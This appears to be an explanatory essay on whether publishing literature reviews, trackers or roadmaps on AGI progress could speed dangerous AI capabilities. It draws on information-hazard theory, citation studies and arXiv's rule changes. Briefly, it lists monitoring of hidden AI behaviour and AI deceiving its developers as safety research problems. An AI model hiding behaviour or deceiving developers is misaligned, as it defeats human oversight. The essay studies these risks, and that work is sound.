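# Can publishing literature reviews on AGI progress speed up dangerous AI capabilities?

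## The question and the terms it needs

A literature review collects and organizes existing research on a subject. Some recent reviews cover progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some AI safety researchers worry that such a review could bring AGI closer before anyone knows how to make it safe. Even when every paper in the review is already public, they worry that capable people could use it to learn where to look.

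Suppose a researcher has compiled the 50 public papers that seem most relevant to near-term AGI and is deciding whether to post the list online. Colleagues who study the risks of AI would save weeks of searching, and so would engineers at the companies trying to build AGI. The decision depends on the list's counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens if the researcher posts it and what would happen otherwise. If the engineers already know the papers, or would find them next month anyway, that difference is small.

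### AGI, capabilities and safety

Which papers belong on the list depends on what AGI means, and researchers define it differently. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, require at least human-level ability in every cognitive domain. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) is more exact, requiring an AI to match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, as measured by the kinds of tests that psychologists give people. The paper takes the abilities to be tested from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition based on more than a century of statistical work on ability tests.

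The AI systems that researchers scored this way in 2025 did not pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares the results of applying rival definitions, attributes the failure to the systems' uneven abilities. They did well in areas that depend on knowledge but badly on more basic functions such as storing long-term memories, and the definition requires them to match humans in every area. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects humans as the standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

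These disputes affect the list because a researcher who compares AI with an educated adult would look for papers on memory, while one who cares about adaptation would look for papers on fast learning. A definition with scores attached also shows what AI still lacks, whether or not anyone writes a review around it.

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research tries to keep them from causing serious harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, divide safety research into four areas:

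- robustness, which helps systems withstand attacks and unusual situations
- monitoring, which helps people spot misuse and hidden behaviour
- alignment, which makes the systems themselves less hazardous, for example less prone to deceive or to seek power
- systemic safety, which reduces risks in the institutions and society around the systems

The researcher can't simply remove the capabilities papers and publish the rest, because the line between safety and capabilities work is too blurred. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so simply training a larger model can look like progress on safety. It was also hard to predict which benchmarks would be free of this problem. A list of safety papers may therefore contain methods that make AI more capable, and the researcher may not be able to tell which ones.

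### From bibliography to roadmap

The same 50 papers could appear in several forms, which differ in how much of the compiler's judgement they contain.

A bibliography contains the least because it only lists titles, perhaps grouped or ranked, but someone still has to choose them. *AI Futurism Reading List*, made for a reading group at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes its selection as opinionated and does not aim to be comprehensive. Readers of a list like this learn what an informed person thought was worth reading, which they wouldn't learn from a search engine.

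An annotated survey adds explanation and comparison. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) wrote *AGI Safety Literature Review* to give a young field an accessible, current collection of references. It lists the safety problems that researchers had identified, surveys attempts to solve them, and covers public policy and predictions of when AGI will arrive. A newcomer could learn from it how the parts of the field fit together, which no single paper in its bibliography would have taught them.

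A progress tracker follows results over time, and its makers have to decide which results to trust and how to compare them. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) is both a survey and a tracker. It covers 80 papers on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, and 65 of them include rigorous evaluations on standardized test sets. The survey compares what made approaches succeed or fail, discusses the remaining challenges on the path to AGI, and has an online version that is kept up to date. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks AI models with a single index, and in November 2026 it changed the index's statistical method to estimate uncertainty better. People have good reasons to build trackers like these. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that without agreed measurements, researchers struggle to communicate progress and policymakers struggle to govern it.

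A roadmap contains the most judgement, because it also names the remaining sub-problems and how researchers might solve them. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) is a partial roadmap. It lists problems that any plausible AGI would have to overcome and describes the state of each. These include learning from as little experience as a human needs, coping with situations unlike the training data, gaining new knowledge without destroying the old, and knowing what one does not know. The paper uses the list to argue that pursuing AGI directly is premature, but someone who wants to build AGI anyway could use it as a research agenda.

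Such an agenda may not help much. Researchers in a field often already know what the bottleneck is but not how to remove it, so naming it again changes little. A roadmap that also pointed to a promising and neglected solution would help more.

### Information hazards

The standard terms for this worry come from a philosophy paper, *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which defines an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The paper sorts these hazards partly by what passes from one person to another, and three of its types matter most for literature reviews.

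A data hazard is a risk from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a risk from a general idea, even without details. A well-prepared developer may need no guidance beyond the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb, and merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to repeat it. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) applies this to AI. It says the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible, and it advises caution in sharing the results of tests for dangerous capabilities.

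An attention hazard can arise even when the ideas and data are already public. Bostrom's example is a country that concentrates its public discussion on defending against viral attacks. An adversary choosing between viruses, conventional explosives and chemical weapons may conclude that viruses are the most promising. The discussion has shortened the adversary's search without teaching them any biology. That search takes effort because there are countless ways to do harm and most of them work poorly. Bostrom concludes that further discussion of an idea can be harmful even after the idea is public.

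A review of public papers is mainly an attention hazard. The papers already contain the technical details and, at least if the review is a plain list, the ideas. The compiler adds salience by selecting perhaps 50 papers out of thousands. The more interpretation a review contains, the closer it comes to being an idea hazard as well, since a roadmap may be the first place where anyone says that several known methods belong together.

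The fit is imperfect because Bostrom's adversary wants to do damage, whereas most readers of an AGI review want to do good research, sell a product or understand the world. The feared harm doesn't require malice, but Bostrom also sorts hazards by their effects, and one of those types covers it. In a development hazard, progress in a field produces new capabilities that have bad consequences. An AGI review would draw attention, and the feared result is faster development.

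Calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* stresses that the term refers to a risk of harm, which may never occur, and that using it requires some specific reason to think the risk exists. Applying it to all biological research, for example, would be unhelpful. In the discussion below the text, its author adds that information can carry a risk of harm and still be worth sharing. Bostrom does not try to weigh the harms of information against its benefits, and he warns that clumsy suppression often backfires. *Spycatcher*, by his account a rather dull book, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

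No particular text is known to have started the worry about AGI reviews, which is best understood as a new case of Bostrom's attention hazard. Levin and Maas raised an early, related concern about their own proposal for a "roadmap to the roadmap", a set of signs by which outsiders could judge how close the field is to having a workable plan for AGI. The signs include whether researchers have broken the problem into well-defined parts and how performance grows with money, data and computing power. Levin and Maas acknowledged that such a document could be an information hazard, but they thought the benefits probably outweighed the risk because they preferred open discussion to governments looking for answers in private. Their proposal concerned measures of readiness, though, and the benefits of publishing a list of the most useful papers might not outweigh the risk.

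### The chain of cause and effect

For the researcher's list to make the world more dangerous, five things have to happen:

1. The list adds something that its readers did not already have.
2. People who are able to advance AI capabilities read it.
3. They change what they do because of it.
4. The change speeds up progress toward AGI.
5. The faster progress raises the risk of serious harm.

One unlikely step makes the whole chain unlikely. If each step had an even chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 3 percent. If any one step had a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of all five would be at most 1 in 100, however likely the other four were. Good evidence for one step is therefore not enough to show that the whole chain holds. For example, a study might show that surveys change which papers people cite. That would help answer whether reviews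 steer attention, but not whether the people whose attention shifted then built anything they would not have built otherwise.

The arithmetic can also understate the worry, because it covers only one route and there may be others. *measuring is not enough anymore*, a post about the evaluator METR, argues that METR's well-known graph of the length of tasks that AI can complete probably drew more venture capital into AI. A reply to the post disputes that the graph had such effects. If the post is right, a tracker can speed up AI by attracting investment, even if no researcher changes topic.

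The fourth link depends heavily on the state of the field. Levin and Maas use the term "surface area" for how readily people can divide a problem and work on its parts at the same time. They argue that in 1932 the United States could have spent 40 percent of its national income on the military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Nobody had yet broken the task into pieces such as isotope separation, metallurgy and explosive lenses. Ten years later the pieces were clear, and more money could speed up the work.

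On this account, a review published while AGI still requires basic discoveries would direct people to problems they cannot yet solve. The same review could speed up progress far more once the remaining problems are well defined and need more people working on them. A review may also help a field reach that stage if it is the first to set out those problems clearly.

For the last link, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster development leaves less time for safety research. Much of that research studies existing AI systems. When development speeds up, researchers spend less time with systems at each level of capability, so they can be expected to know less about safety when the next level arrives. The paper is about rivals racing one another, and some of its claims apply only to them, such as the claim that competition pulls staff and computing power away from safety. But the argument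 about time applies to faster progress from any cause, including literature reviews.

People disagree about whether all acceleration is bad. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* expresses less concern about faster progress on agents built from language models, because these agents work through steps that humans can follow. Which papers a review covers may therefore matter as much as how many people read it.

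Even if every step in the chain holds, the effect may be trivial, so we also need a measure of its size. A convenient one is "days brought forward", the number of days earlier that AGI arrives because of the review. A review that only saves one team a week of reading can bring AGI forward by about a week at most, and only if the rest of the field was waiting for that team. A review that leads the team to a better approach could bring it forward by much more. The number can also be negative, if the review leads capable people to pursue an approach that fails or persuades some of them to work on safety instead.

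## What a review adds to papers that are already public

Posting the list of 50 papers would not make any new experiment or method public, so any effect the list has on what people do must come from something the compiler added.

A review most obviously saves time. *Review Articles, Generative AI and the Remaking of Scholarly Infrastructure* (Nazarovets and Suchikova, 2026) describes reviews as reference points that make searching easier and help researchers settle on shared interpretations. An engineer who would have needed three weeks to find the 50 papers in a review can have them at once. Whoever compiled the review has also decided what to leave out, which is harder than finding papers.

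Some review writers go further and judge which results hold up, so readers can skip methods that worked only in the original tests. Some also connect scattered findings. For example, a team working on memory and a team working on robots may each have half of a useful method but never read each other's papers. Others list the sub-problems that remain unsolved.

A review can also signal that AGI is near, which may affect people who never read the underlying papers. Levin and Maas expect governments to keep asking themselves whether they could reach AGI quickly by spending enough money. A government that came to think so might start a crash programme at once, fearing that a rival had reached the same conclusion. The signal can have this effect even if it is wrong. By Levin and Maas's account, the US defence research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 pursuing what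 people would now call AGI, having misjudged how close it was. If a review led to a similar mistake, a government might waste a lot of money without bringing AGI much closer.

The four kinds of review differ in which of these things they usually supply:

| What the compiler adds | Bibliography | Annotated survey | Progress tracker | Roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less searching | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some |
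| Selection of what matters | Yes | Yes | Only for what it measures | Yes |
| Judgement about which results hold up | Implied at most | Often | Yes | Some |
| Links between scattered findings | Only by grouping titles | Often | Rarely | Yes |
| Open sub-problems | No | Often | Only as low scores | Yes |
| Signal that AGI is near | Weak | Depends on its conclusions | Strong if scores are rising | Strong if few problems remain |

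Nazarovets and Suchikova distinguish descriptive reviews, which summarize what researchers have published, from reflexive reviews, which interpret a field and propose where it should go next. An annotated survey can be either. In *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) expect a good survey to offer a new way of organizing earlier work, a critique of the best current methods, a list of open challenges, and accurate references. An AGI developer would get much more from a survey like that than from a list of 50 paper titles.

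### How public is "already public"?

Some AI safety researchers argue that listing papers in a review can do harm even when the papers are already public, because more people could still learn of them or give them more attention. A paper can be online for years while most of the people who could use it have never heard of it, and those who have may rarely think about it. On this view, hardly anyone gives the most attention to the ideas that would help them most. Even if an idea is already widely known, it may not have spread fully, and then it's better not to spread it even slightly further.

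These researchers also think that warning labels don't help, because calling a method dangerous tells readers that it is powerful. They argue that a post isn't fine just because its effect is small. Many small effects add up, so each person should at least try to have a good one.

The point about attention seems right, but its importance depends on who has yet to notice the idea. Some people who work on biological risks suggest asking whether an idea would be new to a poorly informed attacker, who may learn from something an expert finds obvious. But building AGI takes a lot of computing power and skilled staff, so the readers who matter most are already among the best informed. The 15 percent who haven't noticed the idea may include few people who could do much with it. The point about small effects is weaker, because withholding a review also has drawbacks. A researcher who knows only that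 publishing would affect AGI in the wrong direction can't tell whether that effect outweighs the drawbacks of withholding.

Other safety researchers reply that ideas for improving AI are plentiful, but knowledge of which ones are correct is scarce, and that most papers contribute nothing to AGI. People in the field, they say, are too busy promoting their own favourite approaches to take up someone else's, and they learn to ignore an idea until it has strong experimental evidence or the backing of a respected researcher. These safety researchers point to the history of deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. Some techniques that became standard arguably worked for reasons other than the ones their inventors gave. A lot of brilliant work turned out to have little practical use, including much of the research on Bayesian neural networks, which are meant to represent their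 own uncertainty.

If the scarce knowledge is which ideas work, a list of untested ideas is nearly harmless. But a good review supplies some of that knowledge, as the survey of the ARC-AGI puzzles does for one benchmark. A review by someone with a strong reputation also lends credibility to every paper it lists, which may be enough to make people try a method they would otherwise have ignored. One defender of open discussion still asks people to think twice before publishing a cheap training trick that they have confirmed by experiment.

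How much time this knowledge could save a team depends on how well its engineers can already pick methods that work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 papers propose ways to give AI better long-term memory, that 40 of the methods work in large systems, and that a team needs a week to test one. A team choosing at random would need about 25 weeks, on average, to find a method that works. If 20 of the 50 methods on the researcher's list work, a team choosing from the list would need about 2.5 weeks, which is 22.5 weeks less. The saving would be smaller in practice because no serious team chooses at random. Engineers who can already pick a working method one time in five need about 5 weeks without the list, so the list saves them about 2.5 weeks.

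A review's list of recommended methods is useful only so far as it improves on the reader's own judgement, and an outsider will find it hard to improve on the judgement of engineers at a leading AI company. They can test a new method by training a small model with it and checking whether the model predicts text better. They also keep many results secret, so the reviewer may recommend a method that they tried and dropped a year ago.

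Safety researchers often have no comparable way to test a theory, because many of the problems they study, such as whether an AI system might deceive its developers, have no standard benchmark. They depend more on other people's criticism, so a review that sorts good work from bad may help them more than it helps the engineers.

### Can a review split up the problem?

A list of open sub-problems could have a larger effect than a list of methods if it increased the problem's surface area, in Levin and Maas's sense, and let more people work on the problem at once. Suppose a problem has ten parts, each of which takes a team one year. If each part depends on the one before, the work takes ten years however many teams there are, but if the parts are independent, ten teams can finish in about a year. Funding more teams can then speed up the work, which it couldn't do when the parts had to be done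 in order.

Levin and Maas write that money is also more effective when there are several promising approaches to the same bottleneck, so that one failure doesn't stop everything. It helps, too, if experiments give quick results and if progress depends more on hardware and software than on rare insights.

A review can describe how researchers have split up a problem, but it usually can't split up a problem that they haven't. In 1932 nobody could have written a review that divided up the work of building an atomic bomb, because nobody had discovered fission. *A Beginner's Guide to Scientific Roadmapping* (Marblestone, 2025) argues that a roadmap to human-level play in Atari games or Go would have been hard to write before AI systems reached that level, because researchers didn't know what qualities a solution would need.

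Levin and Maas also require that if separate teams solve the listed sub-problems one by one, their solutions together must produce AGI. Most lists of what AI lacks don't meet that standard. Long-term memory and fast learning may both be necessary for AGI, but a system with both could still fall short, and the best solution to one might not work with the best solution to the other.

In some fields, though, people have divided a problem into parts while writing about it. Marblestone describes workshops where specialists from several disciplines find ways past a bottleneck that no single participant could have fully described. The Human Genome Project came out of meetings in the 1980s at Cold Spring Harbor, a biology laboratory in New York. The BRAIN Initiative, a large American neuroscience programme, grew out of a proposal from a 2011 gathering. An advocate of roadmaps chose these examples,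 and large budgets followed the meetings, so it's hard to know how much effect the documents had by themselves.

People who write scientific roadmaps hope to speed science up. Marblestone works at Convergent Research, which looks for projects that would unblock a field and directs resources toward them. Marblestone says that literature reviews usually look at the past, while a good roadmap identifies a field's bottlenecks so that researchers can break through them or find a way around. If roadmaps speed up neuroscience, there is some reason to expect an AGI roadmap to speed up AGI research, at least once researchers understand the problem well enough to write one.

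A review's contribution also depends on what AGI still requires. In 2020 Levin and Maas thought it most likely that AGI needed more basic research, in which case there would be little for a review to divide into separate problems. But they allowed that the necessary breakthroughs might already have happened without most people noticing, so that only more data and computing power were missing. A review pointing this out could persuade a company or government to start spending, even if it didn't divide up any problems.

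They also considered a world in which AGI arrives suddenly because somebody makes one last discovery or combines existing methods in a new way. In that world, extra money would have done little until then, and a review would be most valuable if it connected findings that nobody had put together. It might do so without listing any open problems.

### Surveys on demand

In 2026, readers can ask an AI system to write them a review instead of finding and judging the papers themselves. Marblestone had already noted in March 2025 that tools such as OpenAI's Deep Research were quickly reducing the effort needed to survey existing literature.

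*SurveyWeave* (2026) presents a system that writes surveys. Three AI researchers rated 25 of the 45 surveys assigned to them and gave a mean score of 4.28 out of 5, with none below 3. But on their scale, a 4 means that a survey is accurate and well organized but mostly summarizes papers without much insight. The raters saw no human-written surveys, so we can't tell from their scores whether the system does better or worse than a person.

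Tests that include human-written surveys have produced conflicting results. In *SurveyAgent-HKA* (2026), human-written surveys still had a clear advantage over the system's. The human survey on AI for recommending products or films, for instance, won because it compared methods clearly, but the system's survey on ways to make language models run faster won because it was better structured and the human survey's definitions were unclear. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), experts in the subject preferred the system's surveys to human-written ones. Both results can be right because the two papers tested different systems. A person who writes a survey in 2026 therefore can't assume it will be better than one from a good tool.

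The *DeepSurvey* system reads papers in full, models the relations between them and analyses their code, so it attempts some of the linking and judging that a good human compiler does. Its references scored higher than those of competing systems, with 0.630 for recall and 0.569 for precision on a scale from 0 to 1, but readers still have a lot to check.

These surveys are intended for AI agents, which carry out research tasks with little supervision. A coding agent did better with a survey from *DeepSurvey* than with surveys from competing systems. This is close to what critics of AGI reviews fear, because a better review led to better work. But the test compared surveys with each other, so it doesn't show how much a survey adds for an agent that can read the original papers. If agents do benefit, a review could speed up research even when no human engineer reads it.

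### The flood of surveys and arXiv's rules

Surveys that take little work to write have also made good ones harder to find. Lin and colleagues studied arXiv, a free online repository where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They searched its computer science section for titles containing words such as "survey", "review" or "overview" and found 10,063 papers from 2020 to 2024. The number grew faster from around 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and its rivals appeared. In about one month, they saw more than five reviews of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to other software.

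Lin and colleagues also compared the references in ten recent surveys on one machine learning topic and found that each pair shared around 60 to 70 percent on average. They suspect that many authors rely on the same AI systems, which keep citing the same prominent papers. The overlap is weak evidence of that, because human experts on a narrow topic would also cite many of the same works. Whatever the cause, they conclude that another survey on a popular topic has almost no scholarly value. If so, it probably gives AGI developers very little too.

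In October 2025 arXiv tightened its rules for computer science review articles and position papers, which argue for a view. *Attention Authors* (2025), its announcement, requires a journal or conference to accept such a paper after peer review before it can be submitted to arXiv. 404 Media reported arXiv's complaint that submissions were often "little more than annotated bibliographies". The Decoder reported that authors must provide proof of acceptance and that arXiv will probably reject papers without it.

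The rule may have missed most machine-written papers. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) compared reviews with other papers on arXiv, using software that detects machine-written text. Reviews were more likely to be machine-written, but the other papers accounted for far more of the machine-written total in every field because there are so many of them.

Monthly submissions to arXiv grew from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026) in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month and three under consideration at once. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

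Gault (2026) reports that arXiv was seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope" and more authors who split one study into several papers. A few prolific authors were taking up so much of the volunteer moderators' time that other papers could wait days or weeks. Avasthi (2026) notes that submissions to arXiv's AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years, but objects that the cap ties the pace of published science to the time volunteers can spare, even though AI tools now let people do real research much faster.

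Neither rule would stop the researcher from posting the list of 50 papers on a personal website. A formal survey would take longer to reach arXiv because it would have to pass peer review, and Nazarovets and Suchikova observe that reviews often arrive after the key debates have moved on. This delay makes a survey of AGI progress less useful to developers at the front of the field. But a new computer science survey on arXiv now comes with evidence that expert reviewers found it sound, so readers have more reason to trust its choice of papers.

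### What a human compiler still adds

A list of the most useful papers becomes more valuable as more papers are published, but AI tools make any one list easier to replace. In the example of the 1,000 papers on memory, suppose the number of papers doubles but still only 40 methods work. A random search then takes about 50 weeks instead of 25, so a good list saves more time than before. But if an AI-written survey lets the team pick a working method one time in three, the team needs about three weeks without the researcher's list and two and a half with it. Withholding the list would then slow the team down by at most half a week.

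A human compiler can still add information that isn't in the public papers. Marblestone thinks nothing is better than candid conversations with the people behind the work, who may know which methods failed even if nobody published the failures. A compiler who has tried the methods has similar knowledge. Including it would make a review more useful, but the argument that everything in the review was already public would no longer apply.

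People also have to think of a question before an AI tool can answer it. An engineer who is sure that larger models will solve the memory problem won't request a survey of alternatives, but might read one by a respected colleague. And if a thousand engineers each request a private survey, they save time but don't end up with the shared view of the field that they could get from all reading the same review.

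Nazarovets and Suchikova expect AI to replace descriptive reviews easily but reflexive ones much less easily, because interpreting a field takes judgement that comes from working in it. They rely partly on comparisons from 2024, when AI-written reviews were coherent but weak on interpretation. The expert preferences in *DeepSurvey* suggest that this gap has since narrowed. A plain list of 50 papers is already easy to replace. A compiler would add more by making a convincing case for an approach readers had overlooked, especially if they already trusted the compiler's judgement.

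## Measured effects of reviews and lists on what researchers read and cite

Even if the list of 50 papers contains something new to its readers, it only has an effect if they act differently because of it. They may read a paper they would otherwise have missed, cite it, or change what they work on. Changes in what they work on matter most for AGI and are the hardest to observe. Citations are an unreliable sign of such changes, because a researcher can cite a paper after reading only the abstract, and an engineer at an AI company can build on a method for a year without citing it.

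Studies show that reviews and lists affect what people read and cite, sometimes by a lot. There is much less evidence that they change what people work on.

### Reviews draw citations away from most of their sources

Most papers lose citations after a review covers them. McMahan and McFarland (2021), in *Creative Destruction*, studied 5.9 million articles published in 1,155 journals between 1990 and 2016. Their reviews were all from the Annual Reviews journals, which invite experts to summarize a field. These reviews cited about 509,000 of the articles at least once.

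Most papers get fewer citations as they age, even if no one reviews them, so McMahan and McFarland estimated a normal citation curve for each paper and looked for a change after a review cited it. They adjusted for the journal, the subject, the paper's length and how easily the paper could have ended up in other reviews. By their estimate, the median reviewed paper can expect nearly 40 percent fewer future citations for each review that cites it. About 30 percent of reviewed papers gain at least slightly, but only about 12 percent of those (roughly 4 percent of all reviewed papers) more than double their citations.

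The likely reason is that later authors cite the review instead of its sources. Suppose that 100 papers a year on AI memory each cite five of the 50 papers on the researcher's list, making 500 citations. After a review comes out, the next year's 100 papers each cite the review and the same landmark paper from the list. Citations to the 50 papers have fallen by 80 percent, and the landmark paper gets all that remain. Yet the researchers citing the review may know more about the other 49 papers from reading it. One of them could learn a method from the review, use it, and cite the review instead of the paper that introduced it. A fall in citations is therefore poor evidence that a review is harmless.

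McMahan and McFarland also looked at which papers later authors cite together. They compared about 6,500 Annual Reviews articles with similar articles published elsewhere, using citations from the seven years before and after each one. Before a review, a young field's papers tend to form several small clusters, and authors mostly cite within their own cluster. After the review, the clusters loosen and authors cite the other papers mainly alongside a few central ones, which often already linked two clusters. For example, after a 1996 review of how geography shapes insect populations, papers on insect evolution and geography began to cite new genetic work.

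This resembles one of the worries about AGI reviews, that they will connect methods from groups who don't read each other's work. But even a paper in an ideal position, central to the field and linking its clusters, became only slightly more central, by a little over a tenth of a standard deviation.

The study can't prove that the reviews caused these changes. Editors tend to commission a review when a field is taking shape, and such a field might reorganize without one. When McMahan and McFarland excluded every later paper that cited the review, they found almost the same pattern. They see this as evidence that reviews influence a field beyond the people who cite them, but we would also expect it if something other than the review had caused the change.

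The results may not apply well to a list of AGI papers. The comparison articles were often reviews too, so the comparison mostly measures the added effect of an Annual Reviews journal's authority, which a list on a personal website lacks. The citation database also leaves out conference proceedings, where machine learning researchers publish much of their best work.

### A randomized test with Wikipedia articles

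In *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, Thompson and Hanley (2017) used 43 new Wikipedia articles to test whether summaries cause changes in science. They paid PhD students $100 each to write articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia didn't cover. In January 2015 they uploaded a random half and kept the rest as a control group. A topic that was about to become popular anyway was equally likely to land in either half, so a difference between the halves would have to come from the uploading or from luck.

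Citations would have been a poor measure, because scientists almost never cite Wikipedia even when they use it. Thompson and Hanley instead checked whether the wording of chemistry papers moved closer to the wording of the Wikipedia articles. They turned each text into a list of word counts and scored each pair of texts by cosine similarity:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

A and B are the two lists of word counts. The top of the fraction multiplies the two counts for each word and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for length. If one text uses "ketone" twice and "catalyst" once, and the other uses each word once, the score is 3 / (√5 × √2), or about 0.95. Two texts with no words in common score 0. Thompson and Hanley gave rare words more weight, so sharing the name of an unusual compound counts more than sharing the word "were".

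They then compared each Wikipedia article with papers from 50 leading chemistry journals over two six-month periods, one ending when the article went online and the other beginning three months later. The average similarity between articles and papers was about 1.48 percent at the start, which is low because most chemistry papers are unrelated to any given topic. For articles that were not uploaded, similarity fell by 0.0255 percentage points as chemists moved on to other subjects. For uploaded articles, it rose by 0.0075 points. The difference of 0.033 points, about 2 percent of the starting level, is the estimated effect of publishing the summary.

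Most of the effect was in the papers closest to each topic. The number of papers in the most similar 4 percent rose by about 7 percent. Thompson and Hanley estimate from this that each Wikipedia article influenced about 250 journal papers. That figure is rough, because they studied one publisher's journals and assumed that papers elsewhere responded in the same way. "Influenced" can also mean that a paper changed only slightly, and nobody can identify which particular papers Wikipedia changed.

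Each article in the experiment cited two or three papers, so the experiment also put a random set of references on Wikipedia. Papers cited in the uploaded articles went on to receive 91 percent more citations than papers cited in the articles kept back. But this comparison covers only 107 papers, and the difference was not statistically significant under one of the three methods used to test it. The result also seems to conflict with the finding that reviews reduce citations to most of their sources. One possible explanation is that scientists will cite a review but not an encyclopedia, so they cite the encyclopedia's sources instead. In this respect, a blog post listing AGI papers may be more like Wikipedia than like a journal review.

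In the same data, the estimated effect of publishing a Wikipedia article was about half that of publishing a journal review. But the estimate for reviews is too noisy to rely on, and neither estimate comes from the randomized part of the study.

Thompson and Hanley found the largest effect among authors in the richest countries and no effect in the poorest, where journals are hardest to get and a free summary might be expected to help most. They suggest that people in poor countries use Wikipedia less, or that readers need access to the journals to follow up what they find. They also found no significant difference in the effect between more and less influential journals. These results are some evidence that well-informed people learn from summaries too, although many authors in rich countries are not leaders in their field.

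Summaries also need readers to have an effect. The chemistry articles, or the pages that Wikipedia's editors merged them into, averaged more than 4,400 views a month. A second wave of 45 articles on econometrics, the statistics of economic data, averaged about 100 views a month each. Thompson and Hanley found a small average effect there but consider that wave too weak to rely on. An AGI list with a few hundred readers might have too small an effect to detect, unless those readers were unusually influential.

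### Machine learning papers shared on X

Machine learning researchers often find papers through social media. *Position* (Weissburg, Arora and colleagues, 2024) studied two X accounts, run by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, that regularly share new papers with a large audience. Each account is much like a running bibliography that selects a few of the many papers published every day.

Weissburg and colleagues matched each shared paper with an unshared one from the same year and the same conference or journal, on a similar topic and by similarly prominent authors. They found matches for 6,890 papers shared by AK and 955 shared by Komatsuzaki. The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for their matches, and those Komatsuzaki shared had a median of 31, compared with 12.

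The people running the accounts may be good at spotting papers that would have done well anyway. They had little time to watch a paper become popular, since they shared half of the papers within a day of release and 95 percent within a week. In the 939 pairs with conference review scores, the shared papers scored no better than their matches. When Weissburg and colleagues used these scores to correct for hidden differences in quality, the estimated effect shrank but remained. This correction works only if the scores reflect the same hidden qualities that attract citations. A paper with an impressive demonstration could excite people on X without impressing reviewers, so some of the gap is probably due to good selection.

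The gap may also exaggerate how much the shared papers gained. Suppose two similar papers would each have received 18 citations, but a post about one leads six authors to cite it instead of the other. The shared paper ends up with 24 citations and the other with 12. The shared paper then has twice as many citations as its match, but only a third more than it would have had without the post. Comparing the two papers can't separate new attention from attention that moved from one to the other.

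Weissburg and colleagues mention two randomized trials in which researchers promoted papers on Twitter (now X) and found no significant effect on citations. They point out that AI researchers use X much more than people in other fields, so the trials don't rule out an effect in machine learning. But the trials are a good reason to doubt that a post doubles a paper's citations.

### Position in a list

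The clearest evidence that attention matters among experts comes from arXiv, which lists new papers in each subject every weekday, roughly in order of submission. *The Importance of Being First* (Dietrich, 2007) found that astrophysics papers at the top of the list later received about twice as many citations as papers further down. This was partly because some authors submitted just after the daily deadline to get the top spot, and their papers tended to be better than average.

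Haque and Ginsparg (2009) separated authors who aimed for the top of the list from those who got there by luck. They studied 23,165 astrophysics papers from 2002 to 2004 and about 22,000 papers from two areas of theoretical particle physics. Authors who submitted in the first few minutes after the deadline were probably aiming for the top. Authors who submitted much later could still reach it if few others had submitted before them, and their papers were probably no better than those lower in the list.

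In the three fields, even papers that reached first place on the list by accident had 44 to 53 percent more early downloads than papers lower down, comparing medians. Years later they also had 38 to 71 percent more citations, though the order of the list was visible for only one day. The gain was modest in absolute terms. Astrophysics papers that landed in the top three places by luck had a median of 12 citations, compared with 9 for those in positions 10 to 40.

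This finding bears on the argument that a list of public papers can't do harm. Every paper on the arXiv list was free, and the same specialists received all of them, with abstracts, on the same day, but which papers they read depended partly on how far they had to scroll. If order alone can affect what researchers read, picking out 50 papers from thousands could plausibly affect it more.

Some details would differ for AGI papers. The studies cover physics two decades ago, when the astrophysics list averaged about 30 papers a day. Computer scientists also read the lists differently. *Last but not Least* (2010) reports that about 85 percent of those who used arXiv's website read the daily lists in reverse order. It found that articles near the end of the lists also gained readers and citations.

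### AI tools that choose what to read

Researchers increasingly use AI to find papers, which could either make human-written reviews less influential or spread them further. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 246 million visits to arXiv papers to compare people who arrived from Bing with people who arrived from Google, before and after Bing added an AI chatbot in February 2023. After the change, Bing users opened books 26.3 percent more often. The papers they opened were about two months newer and had fewer citations.

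Kusumegi and colleagues found a similar shift in what people cite. After researchers began writing with the help of language models, they cited work that was on average 0.379 years (about four and a half months) newer and had slightly fewer citations. If AI search already helps researchers find obscure papers, a human list of overlooked work adds less. But Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused these shifts. Their data also end in June 2024, before tools arrived that could spend many minutes researching a question.

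Since then, AI agents have begun to choose which papers to read. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, Chupilkin (2026) tested 1,000 agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents saw the titles and abstracts of all 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025, and chose which to read in full. Half of them could also see how many earlier agents in their group had picked each paper. These agents chose an average of 14.3 papers, compared with 17.3 for the other half, and together covered 73 papers, compared with 90.

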